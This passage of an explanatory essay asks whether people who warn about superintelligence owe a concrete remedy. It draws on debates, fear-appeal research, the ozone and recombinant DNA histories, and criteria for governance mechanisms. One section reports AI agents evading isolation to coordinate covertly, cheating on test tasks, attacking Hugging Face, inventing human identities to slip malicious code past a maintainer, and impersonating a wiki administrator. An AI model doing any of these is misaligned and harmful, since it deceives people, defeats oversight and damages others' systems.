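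Ball also worried about who would use the regulator's power. He said he wouldn't be alarmed if the Supreme Court voted on every new frontier model and the only question was whether the model would take over the world. He expected all nine justices to vote "no". But he thought a real agency would hear from everyone the technology threatens economically, and a panel that included union representatives might block a beneficial model because it would displace jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with a light rule that only requires companies to make a good quantitative case, before launch, that a system won't overthrow the US government.

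Requiring a drug-style licence is a much smaller demand than the one in the statement, and it may come too late. The signatories want to prohibit development, while such a licence controls release. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly long before there was anything to sell. Two of Tegmark's other comparisons fit better. A company needs permission before it starts building a nuclear reactor, and biologists need approval before certain experiments with dangerous viruses.

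Ball preferred to learn from experience. In his approach, companies release a technology, courts deal with the harms, and standards develop from what everyone has learned, in this case over a decade or more. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits would not help in that case and that they work badly for any disaster whose cost exceeds what a company owns. For biological weapons, he favoured controls at later stages, such as requiring firms that synthesise genetic material to screen their orders. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars but would not work for hydrogen bombs or superintelligence, because even one mistake would be too many.

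The gap between Ball's and Tegmark's estimates of the risk can explain most of this argument, though they were not estimating quite the same event. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies can launch superintelligence with nothing like an FDA for AI. If Ball's number is right, an agency that blocks useful models is probably the greater danger, but if Tegmark's is right, almost any prohibition, even a clumsy one, is better than none.

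Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast and signed the statement, supplies some evidence for Ball's original point. He dislikes the idea of an FDA-like regulator for AI but said he might "hold my nose and go for it" if nothing better were possible. He conceded that turning the petition into effective policy won't be easy but was still glad he had signed. But Ball himself told Tegmark that he would have been open to a call for guarantees about how companies test their models, depending on the specifics. So a more practical text would have lost some of the statement's supporters, though it might have won over Ball, one of its best-known critics.

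### Reasons to warn without a plan

A person can know that a danger exists without knowing how to remove it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Ishual and co-authors, makes this case to researchers who want a ban but won't sign a different one-sentence statement supporting one. AI safety researchers can judge whether anybody knows how to control a superintelligence. The post argues that they have no special skill in timing a pause and don't need it to say what they know.

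Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether "things are moving too fast", and that he wasn't sure (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). If people could only warn once they had a plan, he would have had to keep quiet. The public is better off knowing that someone in his position has doubts.

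This defence works better for a technical judgement, such as "Nobody knows how to control this", than for a policy, such as "Governments should prohibit it". Someone who signs the second statement has already gone beyond technical expertise. Ishual and the co-authors answer that policymakers need clear signals from experts and that inaction isn't neutral. That is a fair reason for experts to speak about policy, but those who do can no longer claim to be only reporting what they know.

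Critics reply that vague alarm can produce bad law, because whoever hears it will supply the missing remedy. Ball's panel, which sets out to prevent a takeover and ends up voting on jobs, is one way this could happen. Alarm can also draw attention to the wrong problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that AI could pose important policy problems without being superintelligent, and that impressive performance on some tasks could mislead people into expecting general humanlike intelligence. The risk of bad law is real, but it is a reason for people who warn to say more, because others will write the law even if they say nothing.

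People who agree on the danger may want different laws. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed because he saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. A licensing agency that satisfied Mullen might do nothing for the workers who concerned Bannon. Ishual and the co-authors also note that after any change of wording, the organisers have to ask every earlier signatory again. They propose putting the details in a separate paper, where each expert can argue for the kind of ban they prefer.

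But the disagreement comes back later, and meanwhile the organisers speak for everyone. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the announcement with which the institute launched the proposal. In it, Tegmark and Stuart Russell interpreted the same sentence differently. Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence. A few paragraphs later Russell, one of the most eminent of those experts, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

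A broad coalition can sometimes agree on more than its organisers first ask. In March 2026 the institute joined trade unions, religious groups and campaigns such as ControlAI and Pause AI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Ekō, which also endorsed the declaration, has been collecting signatures through Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* for a text that repeats the 2025 prohibition almost word for word. That text also calls for off-switches, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and a ban on designs that let a system copy itself or resist shutdown. These are still principles, but a drafter could start from them.

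Some people who warn about AI leave out the details of a remedy because opponents will attack them. Opponents have attacked Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes, for example, and the 2023 pause letter. Mowshowitz declined to sign that letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He writes that people have used the letter for years to browbeat or mock anyone who suggests that advanced AI might be dangerous, as if that person must have wanted the pause.

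Critics can cite the same episode, arguing that a demand nobody can carry out may discredit the cause, as the call for a pause did. On this view, its detail did less damage than its impracticality. Leaving out details doesn't protect a statement either, because opponents can supply their own. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the signatories want to stop only superintelligence.

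The remaining defence is that officials have tools that researchers lack, such as the power to license a company or inspect a data centre. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, US states have a political opening and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens, which puts the responsibility on people who can pass laws. Even companies that want to slow down may need official help, because competition authorities may treat two companies that agree to hold back a product as a cartel. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has shown interest in a "no-action letter", in which the Federal Trade Commission would publicly signal that it won't treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel.

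But the critics' best reply is that insiders know things officials don't, and officials need that knowledge to decide where to use their tools. Ball joined OpenAI in 2026 partly because he had concluded he couldn't think clearly about frontier companies from outside. He expects companies to make the most important decisions, about which models they use internally and how far they automate research, before any public release. A law that takes effect at release would miss those decisions. He also complains that officials imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, and he partly attributes the government's conduct that season to a lack of context. Ball's employer now has an interest in the answer, but the knowledge gap he describes is hard to dispute.

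### When a duty to propose arises

The duties of someone who warns of a danger depend mostly on how much of the danger they control and how much they ask of others. Someone who only reports a danger has a duty to be accurate. If they also want the state to forbid an activity, they are asking for force to be used against people who may disagree, and they should be able to say roughly who would have to stop doing what.

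An employee who resigns has little control afterwards and no staff to draft a bill, but does have knowledge. Their main duty is to share it as precisely as the law and any confidentiality agreement allow, and to separate what they saw from what they fear. Legislators can use answers to plain questions, such as who can stop a training run and which safety measures staff asked for and did not get. A former researcher who can answer those questions has done more than one who attaches an amateur treaty to a warning. If they also know of a decent proposal, they can mention it in one sentence, and they have a stronger reason to do so with an audience of 150 million than with an audience of 150. Coxon had endorsed such a proposal before he left, as one of about 1,000 AI researchers who signed a joint statement in favour of international coordination between governments (Σγούρδου, 2026, *«Δεν θέλω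 να συμμετάσχω σε αυτό»*).

The duty is much stronger for a campaign group, which asks for laws, raises money to get them, and can hire lawyers. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has more than 35 full-time staff. Such a group can reasonably keep its petition to one sentence, but it needs a worked-out proposal by the time a legislator asks for one, which can happen quickly. Popular video creators are promoting a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements" on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, and in 2026 the Center for AI Safety undertook to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The call offers more of a remedy than the center's 2023 extinction statement, but a lawmaker who receives it will still want to know which agreement, between whom, and what to vote for. The Future of Life Institute seems to accept this. After world leaders discussed superintelligence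 at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but added that the urgency "requires practical solutions".

A company that warns about AI and keeps building it has the strongest duty to propose a remedy. It is creating the danger it describes, knows more about its own systems than anyone outside, and can change what it does without waiting for a law. *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) reported such a warning in September 2026, and the natural question was what OpenAI itself would do and when. Companies answer that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead, and that agreeing to stop together may break competition law. Both points limit what a company can do by itself, but it can still publish the conditions under which it would stop, name the law it would support, or ask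 the competition authorities for clearance.

People with other interests still need to check its proposals. Ball warns that companies can present anti-competitive moves as safety measures, and he counts some of Anthropic's safeguards among them, though he was about to join Anthropic's main rival when he said so. He also told Tegmark he doubted any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects.

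## What happens after a warning without a remedy?

Critics predict that vague warnings will do harm. Lorenz expected the fear that Coxon's post spread to produce terrible policy. Critics also expect such warnings to leave people frightened with nothing to do, like Forlini's friend. Psychologists have tested parts of these predictions for decades, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and driving, and since 2025 a few researchers have tested messages about AI. The effect on policy is harder to study, and the best evidence comes from a few historical cases.

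### Fear and the belief that action will work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into doing what it recommends. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. They ignore the message if the threat seems minor, and otherwise ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who answer yes to both act against the danger, while the others try to get rid of the fear instead. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who keep texting and persuade themselves that they can do it safely.

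*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) reviewed earlier experiments and found the pattern the model predicts. Strong fear combined with strong assurances of efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear with weak assurances produced the most defensive reactions. On this account, a reader who believes Coxon but sees nothing that would help may dismiss him as a crank or stop reading about AI.

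The largest test was *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 separate samples from 127 papers, covering 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of a group that saw a frightening message with those of a group that saw a milder message or none. The paper combined the results using a standard measure called *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). A *d* of zero means the message had no effect, and a negative *d* means it backfired.

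The average effect size (*d*) was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. When the message also assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it, *d* was 0.43, or about 67%. Without either assurance, it was 0.21, or about 58%.

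These figures support a mild version of the critics' prediction. Frightening messages worked about half as well without the assurance, but they still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired. The defensive reactions Witte and Allen describe could still occur, since some people may turn away while a larger number move a little in the intended direction. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

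The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways, because most researchers did not assign the assurance at random. More than half of the samples were university students. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average effect was only 0.14, and the margin of error extended to zero. Many of the studies measured what people said they thought or intended, which is easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour, in which the frightening version made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

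A more basic difficulty in applying this research to Coxon is that every fear appeal, by definition, recommends something. The messages that scored 0.21 told people to stop smoking or get a check-up, and left out only the assurance. Coxon's thread gave the general public no instruction, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about it. They are better evidence about a message such as "call your representative about AI".

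In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined which kind of assurance matters. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had a stronger effect on intentions and behaviour when they stated that the recommended action works. Telling people they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference. A campaigner who follows this finding would spend less time explaining how easy it is to phone Congress and more explaining why the call would help.

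It is harder to explain how acting would help against AI risk than against tetanus. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, but a phone call to a legislator protects people only if enough others call, legislators pass a law, and the law works on companies that would rather ignore it and on countries that never agreed to it. If any of these steps looks hopeless, people will see little point in calling. A warning that comes with a good governance mechanism should therefore persuade more people to act, even if few of them read the details.

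### Experiments with messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested on individuals the common worry that extinction warnings cause bad policy by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and disinformation. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, the study consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

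*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from the same year, similarly concluded that attention to immediate harms in public debate had held steady or grown while talk of extinction increased. Neither result establishes what happens inside institutions. Legislatures have limited hearing days and foundations have limited budgets, so time and money could shift from immediate harms to extinction risk even if nobody's opinions change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

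The evidence on whether warnings of extinction make people act is less favourable. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

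This method ranks messages, but it can't show whether the lowest-ranked one moves people a little, not at all, or in the wrong direction, because everyone in the survey saw a message. It also records only what people expect to do. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected this worry with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

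A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. The trial scored each harm by how willing people were to act afterwards, relative to the most mobilising harm, environmental damage, which was set at 100. Job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The American and British results differ on jobs, but extinction ranked at or near the bottom in both.

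Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The evidence for the first is weaker than they suggest. They rely on a theory about reminders of death, but when Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of its predictions, the data supported none of them. The third fits better with the success of messages about children and local environmental damage, though people worried about those harms also have obvious things to ask for, such as an age limit on chatbots or the rejection of a planning application. None of these AI experiments tested the critics' claim directly by comparing the same extinction warning with and without a remedy.

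The closest thing to a test of viral alarm comes from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Frightening or depressing information increased people's willingness to share a message by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But no intervention got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced their effort. These results suggest that an alarming post like Coxon's would spread widely, but very little can be inferred from its 150 million views about how many viewers did more than view or share it.

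### Ozone: a partial remedy and a thirteen-year wait

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light there breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, and that each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The paper described the chemistry but proposed no remedy. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society that September, they called for an end to the release of CFCs.

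So they had a goal almost from the start, and they also had a remedy that people could apply at once to spray cans, which accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and shoppers could buy roll-on deodorant. Some did so before the law required it. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, after the National Academy of Sciences largely backed the chemists' argument.

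Refrigerators, foams and electronics cleaning were more difficult, because industry had no ready substitutes for CFCs. World CFC production fell and then began to rise again. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted a hole like that. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

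The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 supplied most of the missing mechanism. It named the chemicals, froze their use at 1986 levels, and required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten more years. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join. The parties also agreed to review the limits regularly as the science changed, and in 1990 they tightened the limits to a full phase-out. However, the 1987 text left it to later meetings to write the procedure for dealing with countries that broke the rules.

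Molina and Rowland could not have designed the Montreal Protocol in 1974. Diplomats, atmospheric scientists and chemical engineers developed it over the next thirteen years, helped by the discovery of the ozone hole. Critics can fairly answer that the two chemists gave them a very good start. They had identified a short list of chemicals made by a few companies, and anyone could in principle check whether those companies had stopped releasing them. Nobody has a similarly short list for superintelligence, and if those who warn are right about the speed of AI research, there will not be thirteen years to develop a remedy.

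### Recombinant DNA: a pause with a next step

The second warning of 1974 was narrower. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. In July, eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in *Science* about the possible dangers. Berg had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

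The letter would have satisfied Forlini. Its signatories asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked for extra caution with experiments that used other animal DNA. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

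The biologists did not know what the final rules should be, so they asked for a meeting to work them out. About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to match safety measures to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and some experiments should not go ahead at all. The NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and scientists who broke them could lose their funding.

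People who want AI researchers to pause often cite Asilomar, and in one way it is the best reply to the view that a warning needs a complete plan. A clear list of things to stop, a reason for stopping and a date for the next discussion were enough to begin with. But the scientists who had to stop were a fairly small group, many of them depended on the same public funders, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Private companies followed the guidelines only voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s but passed none.

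The letter also did not prevent all the alarm that critics of vague warnings fear. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months before allowing them under local rules. Some biologists thought their colleagues had invited this kind of panic by speaking in public. Others complained that Asilomar had let scientists regulate themselves and had set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The feared accidents did not happen, perhaps because the rules worked or because the danger was small to begin with. The NIH relaxed most of the restrictions over the following years.

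### The warnings that nobody remembers

People often cite the warnings about ozone and recombinant DNA because action followed them. Many other warnings have been forgotten, some because they were wrong and some because nobody acted on them, so a person who reasons only from the famous cases will overestimate how often warnings succeed. In a hypothetical case, scientists issue 100 warnings and ten lead to new rules. If people later remember nine of those ten and only nine of the other 90, half of the warnings they remember will have led to rules, compared with one in ten of all the warnings issued.

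The same bias affects cases on the critics' side, because spectacular failures are also easy to remember. In 1976 US health officials warned of a swine flu pandemic and had a vaccine ready for the whole population. More than 40 million people took it. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The remedy was precise and practical, but it did not protect the public from bad policy and, if anything, let officials act before they knew how serious the threat was.

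To estimate how much a remedy helps, researchers would have to list warnings as people make them, record whether each includes a remedy, and follow all of them for years. Without such a study, the historical cases can illustrate how a warning leads to rules, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

### From the July incidents to the September agreement

The AI case is still recent, but its first weeks are well documented. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes three incidents that were public by the time of Coxon's post. The best known was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it without payment from OpenAI and found it much larger than outsiders had assumed. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged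 more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents had worked out a general way to cheat on any task in the test, whereas Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had expected to find them stealing an answer key. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, though she is not new to the subject.

In the second incident, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several human identities to win over its maintainer. In the third, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at times posing as its administrator. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it.

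These events had changed what people inside the companies were willing to say even before Coxon's thread of 8 September. By then, employees had published the statement Pacing the Frontier, Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns, and Aidan Clark had expressed doubts publicly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that four days after the thread, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models and setting out three steps for doing so. Within days, Altman and Elon Musk had also said that AI development needed to slow down.

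ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that this agreement came after Coxon's warning. It also came after the incidents, so the order of events can't show how much either contributed to it. Coxon's thread was partly a response to the incidents, since he cited the attack on Hugging Face.

Comparisons with other moments help a little. Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement in 2023, before any incident of this kind, and their companies did not slow down. Between July and early September 2026 there were incidents but no viral resignation, and the calls for restraint came mainly from employees and one chief scientist. The heads of rival companies agreed publicly only after there had been both incidents and a viral resignation. Most likely, the incidents did more than Coxon's post to change minds, while the post made it awkward for chief executives to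 stay quiet and so led them to speak sooner. Amodei may also have been planning to publish that week anyway, since an essay of that length, with a three-stage plan, is a lot to write in four days.

In either case, the remedy did not come from the person who gave the warning. Coxon had suggested in general terms an agreement between companies, and Amodei, who runs one of them, filled in some of the details. Anthropic immediately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This counts against the prediction that a vague warning yields only anxiety. It doesn't yet refute Lorenz, whose prediction was about policy, because by 16 September governments had not made any new rules in response, good or bad.

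### Public support and political resistance

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a Gallup poll published in 2025, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities. Both polls predate Coxon's post, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The Gallup question also combined safety with data security, so someone who mainly cares about their personal data could have answered yes without considering superintelligence.

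But opinions like these put little pressure on politicians unless people care more about AI than about other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but the figure had not risen despite three years of prominent warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide it.

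In September 2026 President Trump pushed back against the executives' calls for a slowdown, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing public offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it worked on safety. As ABC News points out, each company could in theory have slowed down at any time without anyone's permission. However, their proposals depended on rivals doing the same and, to some extent, on help from a government that opposed a slowdown.

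## What must an adequate mechanism achieve?

How much AI development would have to slow down depends on what the slowdown is for. A six-month pause might give software companies time to fix the security holes that a new model can find, but it would be nearly useless if researchers need another 20 years to learn how to control a superintelligence.

### Adequate to what?

The most demanding standard is prevention, which means that nobody builds a superintelligence until there is good evidence that it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how governments could implement the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. The agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI concedes that the agreement would harm technological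 leadership, industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

By this standard, a mechanism that stops nine dangerous projects out of ten has failed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, defines dangerous models broadly, as those that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. For now, the paper asks governments only to keep the ability to restrain AI, because some of the changes that would remove that ability, such as the spread of chips to untracked places, are hard to reverse.

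A weaker standard is to gain time for safety work. A delay meets this standard if people's ability to control AI systems improves faster than their ability to build them, even if somebody eventually builds a superintelligence. In his introduction to a June 2026 podcast interview with a safety researcher, Tom Reed wrote that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence and that nobody has a strong argument that the plans will work. The two discussed whether governments should slow development until researchers know which methods to trust.

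Under the remaining standard, resilience, a mechanism is adequate if society can absorb the harm AI does and recover from it, using measures few people would regret if the worst fears turned out to be wrong. People who hold this view accept that AI can cause harm, and they have detailed reasons for rejecting the other two standards.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the real chance was either 0 or 100%, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether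 the war is coming.

They also expect ordinary caution to catch most failures. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They see deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and many of the defences lie outside the system.

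The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face complicates this argument because OpenAI's models did the damage during a test, before anybody had trusted them with a consequential job. But Hugging Face showed resilience by noticing and containing the intrusion on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can use probabilities to decide how to respond to AI risk. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents and poker players from a precise model of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Compromise between people who disagree about AI risk is difficult too, because some measures reduce one danger but worsen another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help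 contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in those companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their main objection is that if most software depends on a few models, one flaw exposes all of it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of the weights would also defeat the policy at once. They instead recommend protecting a free press and fair labour markets, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they argue would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also cautiously favour open models and competing regulators, because they accept that both could make a superintelligence harder to control.

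A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, supported the argument with the history of computer security. For years, anybody has been able to download automated tools that find software vulnerabilities at a superhuman scale. Defenders used these tools to good effect, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet years were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that governments have done little about resilience so far. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government is not good at supplying.

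Dean Ball reaches a similar policy from a very different forecast. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence was 80 to 90% likely within 20 years, but he doubted that it would turn on people. He said that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI seeking power would probably try to create enormous economic value. This is not very reassuring, since a business needs workers and customers and a superintelligence might need neither. His better argument is that an overnight takeover would depend on physical equipment, which people replace slowly.

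Ball mainly fears that governments will commit too early to the wrong rules. He worries, for example, about an AI company worth $50 trillion, and thinks widely available open models might keep any company from becoming so powerful. A law that suppressed those models to stop rogue AI could help create such a company. He admits that open models may be a terrible idea. Since nobody knows yet, he would wait, except where the threat is well defined or the measure helps in almost any future. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, transparency rules and whistleblower protection among the exceptions.

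Ball wants layers of imperfect defences against catastrophic misuse. If DNA suppliers screen every order longer than 50 units, a terrorist can buy pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them together. Other defences, such as intelligence work and monitoring for new pathogens, then have to catch the attack. He described this as a series of 95% solutions. If three layers each stop 95% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 8,000 gets through. But an adversary that could study all three layers would look for a method that beats them together, and if it found one, the failures would no longer be independent. Layers make sense against disasters that society can survive and learn from. Ball and MIRI mainly disagree about whether loss of control to a superintelligence is such a disaster.

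### Nine criteria

People who choose different standards can ask the same questions about a proposal, although they will accept different answers. Nobody has published the nine criteria below as a set. Most have a clear source in work on AI agreements, law or regulation. The criteria on speed and on the use of the time gained combine points that several writers make separately.

| Criterion | Definition | Test question | A way to fail |
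|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | The parties name what they want to prevent | Which harm should become less likely? | The only aim is "responsible AI" |
| Observable line | Crossing the line is visible before the harm occurs | Could an inspector spot a breach before any damage? | A ban on "AI that causes extinction" |
| Trigger and exit | Named observations start, tighten and lift the restriction | What would start it, and what would end it? | A promise to pause "when necessary" |
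| Authority to compel | Somebody has the legal power to order a stop | Who can stop an unwilling developer? | A request that a company may refuse |
| Verification | Parties that distrust each other can check compliance | Would a rival believe the evidence? | Companies report on themselves |
| Incentives | Complying pays better than cheating or staying out | Why would a likely winner of the race comply, and why would an outsider join? | Members stop and outsiders catch up |
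| Speed | Officials can act before the danger outgrows the rule | How much could capabilities change between the first sign and an enforced order? | A limit that takes two years to amend |
| Plan for the time gained | Named people do named work during a delay | What should be true at the end that is not true now? | Developers spend the pause preparing to race |
| Limits on power | Law confines the mechanism to its purpose | Who can overrule it, and when do its powers lapse? | An emergency power with no end date |

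### A line that inspectors can see in time

Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* why a mechanism should state the harm it is meant to prevent. One country might agree to limit AI because it worries about rogue systems, another because it worries about engineered pandemics, and a third because it worries about unemployment. They would then disagree about when the danger had passed. They might also need different rules from the start, since a limit aimed at pandemics could allow a model that replaces millions of office workers.

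Katalina Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that a ban defined by the harm itself, such as one on any AI that could lead to human extinction, would be useless because nobody could establish a breach until it was too late to enforce the law. Other laws can be enforced before harm occurs. Under European data protection law, a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

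Hernandez slightly overstates the problem. Many legal systems punish people for recklessly endangering others even when nobody gets hurt, so a court could in principle act against a model that merely "could" cause extinction. But the court would have to decide how dangerous the model was, and expert witnesses might put the risk anywhere from near zero to above 90%. A developer therefore could not know beforehand whether a training run was legal.

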